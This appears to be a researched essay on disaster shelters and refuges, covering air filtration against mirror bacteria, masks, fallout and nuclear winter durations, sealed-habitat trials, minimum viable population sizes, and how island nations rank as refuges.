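Fibre filters catch dust and germs, and activated carbon removes many poisonous gases, but neither removes carbon monoxide, which large fires produce. Many of the people who died in cellars during the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 died of carbon monoxide poisoning, even though the cellar walls had held.

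### When outdoor air carries the disease

In 2014 the American charitable funder Open Philanthropy decided against paying for better shelters. Its *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) argued that few threats would kill everyone except the people in a bunker. The only plausible one was an engineered pandemic, and there seemed to be better ways to deal with that.

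The possibility of mirror bacteria has since strengthened the case for shelters. Nobody has created these bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might therefore not recognise them, and the microbes that eat ordinary bacteria might not eat them. If they multiplied in soil and dust, the outdoor air would be dangerous, so avoiding infected people would not be enough.

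Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, worked out for RAND how clean a building's air would have to be. Germs enter a room through the filtered air supply and through leaks, and they leave with the outgoing air or end up in a filter indoors. Their number stops changing when as many leave as enter, which gives

indoor / outdoor concentration = [S × (1 − E) + L] / (S + L + C).

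S is the filtered supply, L is the leakage and C is the cleaning by indoor filters, all in air changes per hour (one air change is a volume of air equal to the room's). E is the share of germs that the supply filter removes.

Patel and colleagues imagine a warehouse or gymnasium with sealed walls and two high-efficiency filters, one behind the other, each of which stops 99.99 per cent of particles. With one air change an hour through these filters, another through an indoor filter and no leaks, the formula gives a reduction by a factor of 200 million. But the result depends almost entirely on the leaks. If a hundredth of an air change leaks in each hour, the factor drops to about 200.

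To prevent this, fans keep the pressure inside higher than outside, so air flows out through every crack. Patel and colleagues assume in their calculation that this works perfectly, but list it among the things that still need testing, especially in wind and at doors. People would wear masks while working in the hall and sleep inside it in pressurised tents that have a further filter. Airlocks would clean incoming air, clothing and supplies.

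They want a combined 100-million-fold reduction, or 8 logs, where each log is a tenfold reduction. This figure comes from assuming that outdoor air averages 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre over the first year, that a person breathes one cubic metre an hour, and that a single bacterium can infect. With that reduction, a person inhales an average of 0.88 bacteria in a year, which they expect to keep infections below half of essential workers. That is slightly too optimistic, because if the bacteria arrive independently at random, 58 per cent of people inhale at least one (1 − exp(−0.88)). The outdoor concentration would also keep rising, to a million per cubic metre in their scenario. They knew of no structure that had been tested to 8 logs.

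Going outside would be harder still, because workers who spent four hours a day outdoors would need suits with a protection factor of about 15 million. (Patel and colleagues give 43.8 million, but that is the figure for twelve hours a day.) A suit with a factor of one million would allow only about 16 minutes outdoors a day, even if the building let in nothing.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, whose author founded a company to make such shelters, sets a target of 14 logs. It assumes dust storms with ten million microbes per cubic metre and allows a 1 per cent chance that any microbe reaches a group of four people within a year. The proposed shelter is an inflatable tent with several filters in series, placed inside a garage or barn to shield it from wind. Materials, including food storage and power, cost 46,400 dollars for six people, or about 7,700 dollars each. This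 estimate excludes labour, and housing six people assumes a larger, plainer tent than the one the company plans to sell first.

Both proposals draw on experiments with filters in series at the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1970s. The tent's designer relies on the overall result, which was 12 logs of reduction on average and 10 at worst, while Patel and colleagues note that each extra filter seemed to add less. Both can be true. Particles of a certain size slip through filters most easily, so they make up a larger share of the dust that reaches the second filter, which then removes a smaller fraction of it. The filters' misses are correlated, like those of a search drone that misses the same cave on a second pass.

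Water could be as hard to clean as air. The same proposal considers water with 100 million microbes per millilitre, a level that might occur near rotting carcasses. Heating that killed all but one in 10 billion microbes would still leave about ten in every litre, so the author recommends drawing water from an old, deep aquifer instead.

### Masks and taped-up bedrooms

Nobody could build engineered halls for billions of people in an emergency. In 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a cheaper plan in *The four pillars*: masks, protected buildings, early detection and medical treatments. He thinks the first three could be widely in place by the end of 2027 for less than a billion dollars.

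He recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. They typically let in less than a hundredth of the particles in the air, cost 20 to 80 dollars and keep for more than ten years. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear them, the healthy person's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000, but only if the masks also filter exhaled air, which many models don't. Patel and colleagues therefore specify filtered exhalation for a fast-spreading human disease, and add equipment that cleans workplace air by the equivalent of 2.5 air changes an hour.

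The price of the masks is less certain than the plan suggests. At $50 each, 40 million respirators for American essential workers would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, but a poorly fitting mask leaks at the edges however good its filter is.

For homes, he wants a guide that would let ordinary people retrofit a building within two weeks and achieve 3 to 5 logs. He suggests turning household insulation into filters, blowing air through them with a furnace fan, and disinfecting surfaces with a liquid made by running electricity through salt water. He also proposes studying ultraviolet lamps and triethylene glycol, an industrial vapour that seems to kill germs in air. Testing and writing the guide might cost 5 to 10 million dollars a year. In quick trials with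 only tape and towels, his colleagues cut the number of the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold, or 1.5 logs.

The three targets are very far apart.

| Proposal | Outdoor air assumed | Reduction wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *The four pillars* | not stated | 3 to 5 logs |
| Patel and colleagues | 10,000 bacteria per m³ | 8 logs |
| *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* | 10 million microbes per m³ | 14 logs |

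Someone in a 3-log room would inhale about ten bacteria an hour at the outdoor concentration Patel and colleagues use, and someone in a 5-log room would inhale one every ten hours. Home shelters would work against mirror bacteria only if the outdoor air were much cleaner than that, if infection took many more bacteria, or if people added other protection, such as sleeping in masks. Nobody knows the true concentration or the infectious dose. Against an ordinary airborne virus, even a 1-log reduction would help a great deal.

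Cheap equipment can achieve that. In *Could a cheap, DIY air filter help rid your home of viruses?*, Thompson (2023) describes US Environmental Protection Agency tests in which a 60-dollar home-made filter outperformed expensive commercial ones. Ten-year-olds in Connecticut built one of the filters tested. But these devices clean air that is already indoors. If outdoor air leaks in at half an air change per hour and the filter provides ten air changes per hour, Patel and colleagues' formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 21, or 1.3 logs.

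A house needs a powerful fan to make air leak only outwards. *Surviving mirror life*, by a building specialist who has tested thousands of homes, recommends keeping the indoor pressure 25 pascals above that outdoors. A typical older house in the north-eastern United States leaks about 6,800 cubic metres of air an hour at 50 pascals and roughly 4,300 at 25. Careful sealing cuts that by a quarter to a third, to about 3,000. The strongest American furnace fans can move up to 3,400, but a dense filter would reduce their airflow. Bathroom and kitchen fans, often the strongest in homes elsewhere, move about 70 to 140.

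Very airtight modern houses look more promising, because reversing one fan in their ventilation systems might be enough. In leaky houses, families could seal off a single room. According to the paper, people usually look for leaks in the wrong places, such as windows and doors, and the approach still needs field tests.

Wind may also make the 25-pascal standard inadequate. When wind strikes a wall squarely, it exerts a pressure of at most half the air's density times the square of the wind's speed. A wind of 23 kilometres an hour can therefore produce 25 pascals, and a gust of 46 kilometres an hour can produce 100. This is a good reason to pressurise a tent inside a building rather than the building itself.

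### The infected guest

David Vetter, an American boy born without a working immune system, lived for twelve years in sterile rooms and plastic enclosures. He died in 1984 after a bone marrow transplant from his sister. Her marrow carried a common virus the doctors had not detected.

A refuge faces the same problem whenever somebody enters. If a share p of the population is infected and a refuge admits n people at random, the chance of admitting at least one infected person is

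1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the population is infected and 100 people enter, the chance that at least one of them is infected is 63 per cent. If they all share rooms and air from the start, a single case can infect everyone, and the filters that keep germs out will not stop it. If they first quarantine in ten separate groups of ten, each group has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case, and on average nine groups stay uninfected. Each group needs its own air, toilets and food deliveries, and the quarantine must last longer than symptoms take to appear.

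Air pressure can also help isolate a sick person. Their room should have lower pressure than the rest of the house, so that air flows in and carries germs out through a window or duct. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, tested this in a manufactured home under 17 combinations of conditions, using equipment as simple as a window fan.

Quarantine fails if an infection causes no symptoms for longer than people are willing to wait. HIV often takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness. Patel and colleagues consider an airborne disease that infects half the population before anyone has symptoms, with cases doubling every 1.6 days. At that point even a group of ten would almost certainly include an infected person, so the refuge would need a test that could detect the disease.

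They propose reading the genetic material in nose swabs and aircraft sewage every day to look for anything new that is spreading. They estimate each system would cost around 130 million dollars a year. The aim is to detect the disease before 1 per cent of people have caught it, so a refuge that filled up on the day of the alarm could still have that 63 per cent chance of admitting a case.

Better air would also be useful without a catastrophe, and people are more likely to maintain equipment they use every day. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is funding teams to reduce respiratory illness by 25 per cent among users of buildings such as day-care centres. Each team has to achieve this with a 10 per cent return on the money spent, and will collect up to four years of data.

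### Getting inside in time

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Governments need some of that time to confirm the launch and sound the alarm. If people have ten minutes left and walk at 5 kilometres an hour, they can reach a shelter up to about 800 metres away. In a city with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, about 10,000 people live within that distance. If one person a second gets through the door, 600 of them get inside in ten minutes.

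Crowds at shelter entrances can be deadly. In March 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of Bethnal Green underground station in London, which served as an air-raid shelter, even though no bomb fell nearby that evening.

People with shelters in their own basements don't have to walk to one, but many use these shelters for storage. Swiss rules allow five days to get a shelter ready, and Finnish rules allow three, because planners in both countries are counting on a crisis that builds up over days. In a surprise attack, some households would still be clearing out their shelters when the missiles arrived. Officials with bunkers may do no better, and Beckstead doubts that American leaders would have enough time to reach theirs.

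People outside the blast area often have half an hour or more before the first fallout arrives. For a pandemic, the warning could be days or weeks. *The four pillars* sets a goal of getting masks to essential workers within 24 hours, and *Surviving mirror life* assumes two weeks to prepare a house.

### Who has a place

Switzerland has added shelters since the figures Beckstead used. Its authorities now count about 370,000, with roughly one place for every resident. The table gives rounded official figures for several European countries, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

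| Country | Shelter places | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | 9 million | about 100% |
| Finland | 4.8 million | 86% |
| Sweden | 7 million | 66% |
| Norway | 2.5 million | 45% |
| Germany | 480,000 | 0.6% |

A national average can hide local gaps. People who build single-family houses in Switzerland usually pay the fee instead of building a shelter, so their place may be in a public shelter some distance away. *The four pillars* says Switzerland and Finland have shelters for all their citizens. This overstates Finland's coverage, but the paper is right on its main point, that the two countries' shelters would protect about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

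Russia's invasion of Ukraine has revived shelter building elsewhere in Europe. In January 2025 Norway's government proposed requiring shelters in large new buildings again, a rule it had dropped in 1998. A Polish law that took effect the same month commits at least 0.3 per cent of national output a year to civil protection. Since 2026, Polish developers have had to design the underground floors of new apartment blocks so that people can shelter there. In June 2025 the head of Germany's civil protection office called for a million shelter places in tunnels, underground stations and garages. Such spaces could be ready much sooner than new bunkers and would stop debris and much of the radiation, but most have no filters or blast doors.

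Private companies offer much longer stays to far fewer people. By 2010 the American firm Radius Engineering said it had built 1,100 shelters, with room for 10,000 people and supplies for six months to five years. By 2012 Vivos, another American firm, had finished one shelter in Indiana and received about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places. These figures, which Beckstead took from the sellers, describe places sold or planned, not tested protection.

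Open Philanthropy counted such shelters as evidence that the world was already fairly well protected. The argument has some merit, because room for 10,000 people is twice the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold, but the shelters only help if the customers are at home when disaster strikes. About a third of Radius's shelters were in the Washington area, which would be among the first targets in a nuclear war.

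## How long people can stay inside, and which catastrophes they can outlast

The Vivos shelter in Indiana is meant to hold food for one year, and operators of the best-stocked private shelters claim theirs can last five. These supplies would easily outlast some catastrophes but run out long before others ended.

### How long the danger lasts

Ordinary fallout weakens about a thousandfold in the first two weeks, so most people need shelter for weeks, and those in the worst places need it for months. A hypothetical weapon could instead spread radioactive cobalt, which has a half-life of 5.26 years and would take about 53 years to weaken as much. Jebari estimates that the contamination would stay lethal for about 60 years. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a weapon, and Beckstead cites two analyses that cast doubt on whether the cobalt could spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

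Pandemics last for months or years. The World Health Organization treated COVID-19 as a global emergency for a little over three years. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes a case study in which Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams argue that China and Western Australia served as refuges for the first two years of the pandemic. A refuge can open before a disease disappears. Western Australia reopened its border in March 2022, when most of its residents had been vaccinated. Reopening this way requires people elsewhere who can still make a vaccine. If a pandemic had killed nearly everyone, a refuge would have to stay closed until the infection died out for lack of people to infect, which might never happen if animals also carried it.

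Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years if it reached the stratosphere, where there is no rain. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes effects that unfold over weeks to more than a decade. Rainfall would change within 10 to 14 days. The land would cool quickly, while the oceans would cool slowly and might stay cool for decades after the smoke had gone. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, modelling puts the lowest temperatures two to three years after the war. People who took shelter with two years of food would therefore come out at about the coldest time.

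The severity of the cooling is much less certain. It depends heavily on how much soot the fires lift into the stratosphere, and researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory have disputed the more severe forecasts. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the National Academies committee's main task was to find gaps in the research. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not forecast the outcome of any particular war. The largest exchange it proposed for future studies has 2,000 warheads, whereas many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. Its report is better evidence that a loss of sunlight could last for years than that any given war would cause one.

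Large volcanic eruptions also dim sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for roughly two years. A much bigger eruption could affect harvests for longer.

Some dangers have no clear end. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for thousands of years, so extreme warming would outlast any store of food. Mirror bacteria that could live in soil would not decay as fallout does, and might still be spreading when a shelter's supplies ran out. In these cases, a shelter could only give people time to develop a remedy.

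| Danger | Rough duration | Existing stores that would last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fallout | weeks to months | Swiss communal shelters (4.5 months) |
| Pandemic | 1 to 3 years | the best-stocked private shelters (up to 5 years) |
| Large volcanic eruption | 2 years or more | some private shelters |
| Nuclear winter | several years to over a decade | perhaps none |
| Radioactive cobalt | 50 to 60 years | none |
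| Extreme warming or mirror bacteria | no clear end | none |

### A hundred people for ten years

A long stay needs less food than one might expect. At 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, 100 people eat

100 × 0.6 × 3,650 = 219,000 kilograms

in ten years. These 219 tonnes would fit into a room 10 metres square and a little over 3 metres high. Keeping the food nutritious is harder, because, as *World ships* (2020) points out in discussing voyages that last for generations, dried food loses its vitamins over time. A few trays of greens under lamps could supply some of them, such as vitamin C.

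If the refuge can't take in outside air, the air supply weighs much more than the food.

| Need of 100 people | Per day | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry food | 60 kg | 219 tonnes |
| Drinking water, at 3 litres each | 300 kg | 1,095 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 84 kg | 307 tonnes |
| Soda lime, to absorb 100 kg of carbon dioxide a day | 400 kg | 1,460 tonnes |

A sensible designer would not store all this, because machines can recycle water, make oxygen from water with electricity, and absorb carbon dioxide in materials that release it again when heated. They replace thousands of tonnes of supplies, but the people inside will suffocate if the machines stop for long and nobody can repair them.

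They therefore need spare parts, and more than the average failure rate suggests. Suppose a refuge has 20 identical pumps, each of which fails at random about once in ten years. Over ten years, it should expect 20 failures, but 20 spares would be enough only 56 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of having enough, it needs 31. Even those won't help if their rubber seals deteriorate in storage, which would be a common-cause failure.

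A refuge also needs more than one person with each essential skill. If it has one surgeon, and she has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it will have no surgeon after ten years. With two surgeons who each face the same risk independently, the chance is about 1 per cent.

Heat is easy to overlook. A hundred bodies give off 10 kilowatts, and a deep shelter with closed ducts can lose it only through the rock. Imagine the shelter as a sphere of radius a in rock with conductivity k. In a steady state, the same heat P crosses every larger sphere of radius r around it, so the temperature falls with distance at a rate of P / (4πkr²). Adding up that fall from the wall outwards gives

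temperature rise at the wall = P / (4πka).

If the shelter has a radius of 10 metres and the rock has a typical conductivity of 2.5 watts per metre per degree, the wall eventually warms by 32 degrees, with more than two thirds of that rise in the first ten years. A wall that started at 12 degrees would eventually reach 44, which people could not survive for long in damp air. These figures leave out heat from lamps, pumps and cooking.

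### Doing without the surface

Baum and colleagues call surface independence the "gold standard" for refuges, because it protects people from the catastrophe and from anyone outside who might threaten them afterwards. A surface-independent refuge could be underground, underwater or in space. To feed the people inside, they consider storing food, growing it, and making it chemically.

They warn that stored food could take up much of the refuge. For 100 people this seems a minor problem, since even 30 years of dry food would fill less than 1,000 cubic metres. Shelf life would probably limit the food supply before space did.

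Growing food indoors takes a lot of electricity. A person eats about 10 megajoules of food energy a day, or 116 watts on average. If lamps and crops together turn 1 per cent of the electricity into food energy, each person needs about 12 kilowatts and a hundred people need 1.2 megawatts. Diesel generators supplying that power for ten years would burn roughly 22,000 tonnes of fuel, about a hundred times the weight of the food it replaced. For a stay of known length, storing food makes far more sense. Indoor farms become attractive when nobody knows how long the stay will be and a reactor can power them. Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor for this reason, and mentions a design meant to run for 30 years without refuelling.

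Chemical synthesis uses less energy than farming, though Baum and colleagues concede that the food may be less pleasant to eat. A refuge could also grow bacteria that get their energy from hydrogen made by splitting water. *Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria* compares this with packaged food and microalgae for crews of five on three-year missions. It converts each system's power use, volume and waste heat into an equivalent mass, because mass is expensive to launch. A bunker has no launch costs, so the best choice may be different. If bacteria or a chemical process turned 10 per cent of the electricity into food, the refuge would need about 120 kilowatts instead of 1.2 megawatts.

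Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat. Removing 1.2 megawatts would take about 29 litres of groundwater a second, if the water warmed by 10 degrees. Ice could absorb the same heat, but about 310 tonnes would melt every day. Baum and colleagues suggest placing refuges near running groundwater or in ice, or laying networks of pipes to spread the heat through more rock. These methods are workable for a refuge that stores its food and needs to remove only a few tens of kilowatts of heat. For a refuge with an indoor farm, the choice of site would depend largely on cooling.

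### What happened in sealed habitats

The best-known trial began in September 1991, when eight people entered Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses covering 1.27 hectares in Arizona. They stayed for two years, growing most of their food and recycling their waste. mceglowski writes in *Mars For The Rest of Us* that nobody has achieved this before or since, and that the complex leaked less air than the Space Shuttle.

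Its oxygen nevertheless fell from 21 to about 14.5 per cent in 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, but the concrete walls absorbed much of it, which hid the cause. Jebari lists depression, factions and poor communication among the crew, and thinks that hunger and lack of oxygen probably made morale worse. A second crew entered in 1994 and left after six months, during a dispute over the project's management.

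In Beijing, two groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The longest single stay was 200 days. The organisers reported that the system recycled about 98 per cent of its materials, despite three power cuts. Lunar Palace took its electricity from outside, and Biosphere 2 relied on sunlight and an outside power plant, so both depended on the surface.

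Six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for the Mars500 experiment, which tested confinement rather than recycling. Two of them accounted for 85 per cent of the conflicts the crew reported. In a refuge of 150, a few people like that could not be sent home and could make life miserable for everyone.

The longest of these trials lasted two years, and nobody has tested ten years underground. Participants in every trial knew roughly when they would come out and could leave in an emergency. Jebari wants refuges with gardens, plenty of space and useful work for everyone, and crews that change every year or so. Each crew would also show what makes a long stay bearable, but only for people who expect to go home.

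### How few people could start again

Ten years is less than half a human generation, so a group loses very little genetic variety while it waits. The loss comes later, if the population stays small. In a population of N people who breed at random, the chance that two copies of a gene come from the same copy in the previous generation is 1 / (2N). The share of genetic variety left after t generations is therefore

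(1 − 1 / (2N))ᵗ.

| Breeding population, if it stays constant | Variety left after 10 generations | Variety left after 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |

The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains the "50/500 rule" that conservationists use. A species needs an effective population of at least 50 to avoid harm from inbreeding, and the figure of 500 is meant to preserve its ability to evolve. The effective population is usually well below the headcount. With M men and F women it is at most 4MF / (M + F), so a bunker with 90 men and 10 women has an effective population of at most 36. Beckstead raises this as a problem for government bunkers and submarines, and notes that the American bunker Mount Weather was at first all-male.

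Australian researchers put the minimum much higher, at 5,000 adults, according to *A Magic Number?* in American Scientist. The forecasting tournament happens to use the same number as its threshold for extinction, but the researchers were estimating what a species needs to last one to ten million years. A group of 500 that grew by 2 per cent a year would pass 5,000 in a little over a century.

The most detailed estimates of how many people an isolated group needs to survive come from studies of space travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage in a ship with room for 500. For each year, the program worked out who died, paired people at random and checked whether they could have a child. With inbreeding forbidden, crews of 25 couples died out in about half of the simulated voyages, and the smallest crew that always survived had 98 people.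 *World ships* quotes the researchers' warning that 98 is "a lower limit", and Live Science reports that a later study by Marin's group found 500 safer.

Another result from the same simulations seems more important for a refuge. When the rules allowed each woman two children on average, a crew of 150 died out after about 630 years, and a crew of 14,000, which was 93 times as large, died out after about 1,300. We would expect this if each generation was about a quarter smaller than the last because some people were infertile or died young, and genetics had little effect. Marin and Beluffi fixed the problem by letting couples have more children whenever the ship had room and start before the age of 35.

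Stored eggs, sperm or embryos could make up for a lack of genetic variety. Hanson thinks they might in principle reduce the number of survivors needed to a single fertile woman. She would still have to do all the work herself.

Work sets a different minimum. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated how many people on Mars could do everything they needed to stay alive without help from Earth. He assumed that, after sleep, meals, rest and an allowance for children and old people, 31.25 per cent of the settlers' time is left for work. A larger group saves time because people share buildings and machines and can specialise. If a lone person would need to work a share r of the time, and the saving grows as a power α of the number of people n, the group survives when

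r / n^α < 0.3125.

Salotti uses a separate exponent for each activity and gets a minimum of 110 people. A simplified version with a single exponent, α, shows how sensitive that number is to the exponent's value. If α is 0.6, a minimum of 110 means that a lone settler would have about 17 times as much work as she had time for. With the same workload, the minimum rises to about 280 if α is 0.5 and falls to about 56 if α is 0.7. Nobody has measured these exponents, and Salotti calls his result a rough estimate.

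His 110 settlers still have to make metal, glass and electrical equipment, because air and warmth on Mars depend on them. Survivors on Earth could give up most of this manufacturing once the surface was safe and live by farming or hunting, as small groups have done for most of human history. Rebuilding industry would be much harder. A single modern computer chip depends on mines, chemical plants and machine makers in many countries, and on thousands of specialists who each know a small part of the process. A group of a hundred people would have only a tiny part of that knowledge, even though it can carry nearly all of the genetic variety it needs.

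Refuge advocates disagree on how to deal with this. Jebari would stock solar panels, small factories and manuals, because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. Hanson expects machines to break down quickly and books to be of little practical help, and thinks used-up resources would hardly slow recovery. Salotti puts the life of modern tools at about ten years, which supports Hanson's view of machines, since many of them might be worn out or useless after a ten-year stay. Hand tools, seeds and practical books would stay useful for longer.

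### Which catastrophes leave a refuge something to do

Beckstead argues that a refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when others could not. He sorted the catastrophes scholars had proposed by whether the last two conditions would hold.

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
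| Too destructive | runaway AI, physics disasters | little, since the people inside die too |
| Not destructive enough | earthquakes, hurricanes | nothing essential, since many others survive |
| Lasting environmental damage | climate change, supernovae | little, since the damage outlasts the stay |
| Sole survivors | possibly an engineered pandemic | a great deal, if such a case exists |
| Food crisis | asteroid impact, nuclear winter | food that others cannot take |
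| Social collapse | an exceptionally bad war or pandemic | people, stores and skills in one place |

Beckstead argues that a refuge would add little protection in a food crisis. The world holds roughly 900 million tonnes of grain in stock, enough to feed everyone for about six months at 0.6 kilograms a day. If no crops grew for five years, the same grain could keep about 820 million people alive, but only if the other nine tenths of humanity got none of it. A refuge with 219 tonnes would barely add to that total. It could matter only if its hidden store stayed intact while people outside fought over the grain or shared it so evenly that everyone starved. Even then, Beckstead argues, an armed group could survive in the same way by seizing a grain silo. He also notes that human ancestors lived through eruptions as large as Toba, about 74,000 years ago, without any stores on this scale.

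Hanson defends refuges with a model of how disasters kill. If S is a disaster's severity and T the total population, he sets the number of deaths D by

1 / D = 1 / S + 1 / T.

When S is much larger than T, the number of survivors is close to T² / S. Hanson also assumes that the chance of a disaster more severe than s falls as s^(−α), with α about 0.41 for wars. Together, these imply that the chance that fewer than x people survive is proportional to x^0.41. Halving the number of survivors that humanity needs therefore cuts the chance of extinction by 25 per cent, as Hanson also finds. He claims that lowering the number from 1,000 to 10 would help as much as a fiftyfold cut in the rate of disasters, but his formula gives a factor of only about 6.6.

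The greater weakness is that Hanson fitted the curve to wars that left most people alive, then extended it to wars that leave a few hundred. He says plainly that he is guessing there. He also applies the curve to earthquakes. Beckstead rejects this because rock breaks before it can store enough energy for a global catastrophe. If the chance of a war that leaves only a few hundred survivors is close to zero, a refuge that would decide whether humanity survives such a war is worth very little.

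Jebari proposes refuges as a last safety barrier against dangers that nobody has foreseen. Each would hold about 150 people, mostly drafted at random as for jury duty, with a few engineers, doctors and gardeners. They could seal the doors from inside, and the state would keep the location secret. Changing the crew every year would weaken both the isolation and the secrecy, because newcomers would have spent only a few weeks in quarantine, and within ten years well over a thousand people would know where the refuge was.

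Beckstead answers that nearly all known catastrophes would kill too many or too few people for a refuge to be decisive, or would act through food shortages or social collapse, and that unknown ones will probably do the same. This was a reasonable guess in 2015, but mirror bacteria, which were not on his list, come close to the sole-survivor case he had trouble finding. They might also cause lasting environmental damage, which would put them in two of his groups. This one example weakens the inference from known dangers to unknown ones, though it doesn't prove Jebari right. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that anything able to cause extinction would be either historically very improbable or unprecedented, which leaves very little to generalise from.

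Some of Beckstead's other classifications also depend on how long the damage lasts. He counts gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from space, among the catastrophes that do lasting damage. In published models, however, the ozone layer recovers from one within about a decade, which would make it a long food crisis instead, and ten years of stores would be worth having. Nuclear winter stays in the category he gave it, but the National Academies put its duration at up to a decade or more, so the one-year stores he found in most shelters would be far too small.

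His sorting is most reliable as a guide to spending. Jebari compares his refuge to a nuclear submarine that costs 2 billion dollars, and says it might cost ten times as much, which is between 13 and 133 million dollars for each of 150 people. Snyder-Beattie's masks, protected buildings and early detection are meant to cost less in total than one such submarine and protect far more people, though only from biological dangers. Beckstead conjectured that work on specific risks, and on ways to produce food quickly in a global shortage, would do more than refuges to prevent a permanent collapse. He is probably right about pandemics and famine, so Jebari's refuge would have to justify its cost by protecting people from dangers that nobody has yet described.

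## Spreading people out: islands, isolated peoples, submarines and space

The money for one very strong refuge could instead pay for twenty modest ones in different parts of the world. Suppose each modest site has an 80 per cent chance of failing, meaning that everyone there dies. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. A single bunker would have to be 99 per cent reliable to do as well, and nobody could test one thoroughly enough to be sure of that.

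The sites are rarely independent, however. Let p be the chance that a site fails by itself, n the number of sites and c the chance of a common-cause failure that disables all of them. Then

chance that every site fails = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

| Number of sites | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 10% chance of a common-cause failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 20% |
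| 20 | 1% | 11% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 10% |

The risk in the last column never falls below 10 per cent, however many sites there are. Going from 20 sites to 40 lowers it by one percentage point, while halving the chance of a common-cause failure lowers it by five. If that chance stays at 10 per cent, one strong bunker with a 5 per cent risk of failing from any cause is better than any number of modest sites.

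Dispersal also divides people into small groups. On average, four of the twenty independent sites survive. But if a lasting population needs survivors from at least three sites, the chance of failure rises from 1 to 21 per cent, and the survivors still have to find one another.

### What makes separate sites fail together

Distant sites can still fail together if they share faulty parts from one supplier, an engineer who carries an infection between them, or software. In July 2024, a faulty update to one company's security program crashed about 8.5 million computers. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, adds shared command systems. If twenty bunkers obey one headquarters, a mistaken order to open the doors reaches all of them. He concludes that separation protects only against specific dangers. An ocean between two bunkers keeps a local fire from spreading to both, but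 it doesn't help if smoke in the stratosphere dims the sun over both.

One event can also cause a series of failures. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Hunga Tonga eruption of January 2022 cut Tonga's undersea communication cables. About two weeks later, while foreign ships were bringing aid, port workers in Tonga tested positive for COVID-19, which the country had kept from spreading for two years. The aid that the eruption made necessary had probably brought in the virus.

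Planners can make common-cause failures less likely by placing sites in different climates and giving them different suppliers, software and staff. This costs more than building twenty copies of one design, and the sites can't share spare parts.

### Which islands rank highest

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each and no land borders, scoring them in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest far behind. A later ranking with 14 factors, which Newswise summarises, had the same top three, followed by Japan and Cuba. The 2020 ranking left out how quickly a government could close its borders, which could decide whether an island escapes a pandemic.

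Boyd and Wilson first assessed how well 38 island nations could feed themselves after a loss of sunlight. They took the food energy each nation produces per person and subtracted the crop losses that climate and crop models predict for different amounts of soot. A nation passed if it could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person a day, roughly enough for people to keep their weight. The table shows the eight that did best. The figures come from a preliminary version of the study, and peer review changed some numbers but not the conclusions.

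| Kilocalories per person per day | 2013 | 27 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,322 | 1,948 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 |

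Five of the eight nations pass even with 150 million tonnes of soot, and Australia could feed another 85 million people. That much soot is probably a worst case. Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate of about 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, and all eight nations pass with 27 million.

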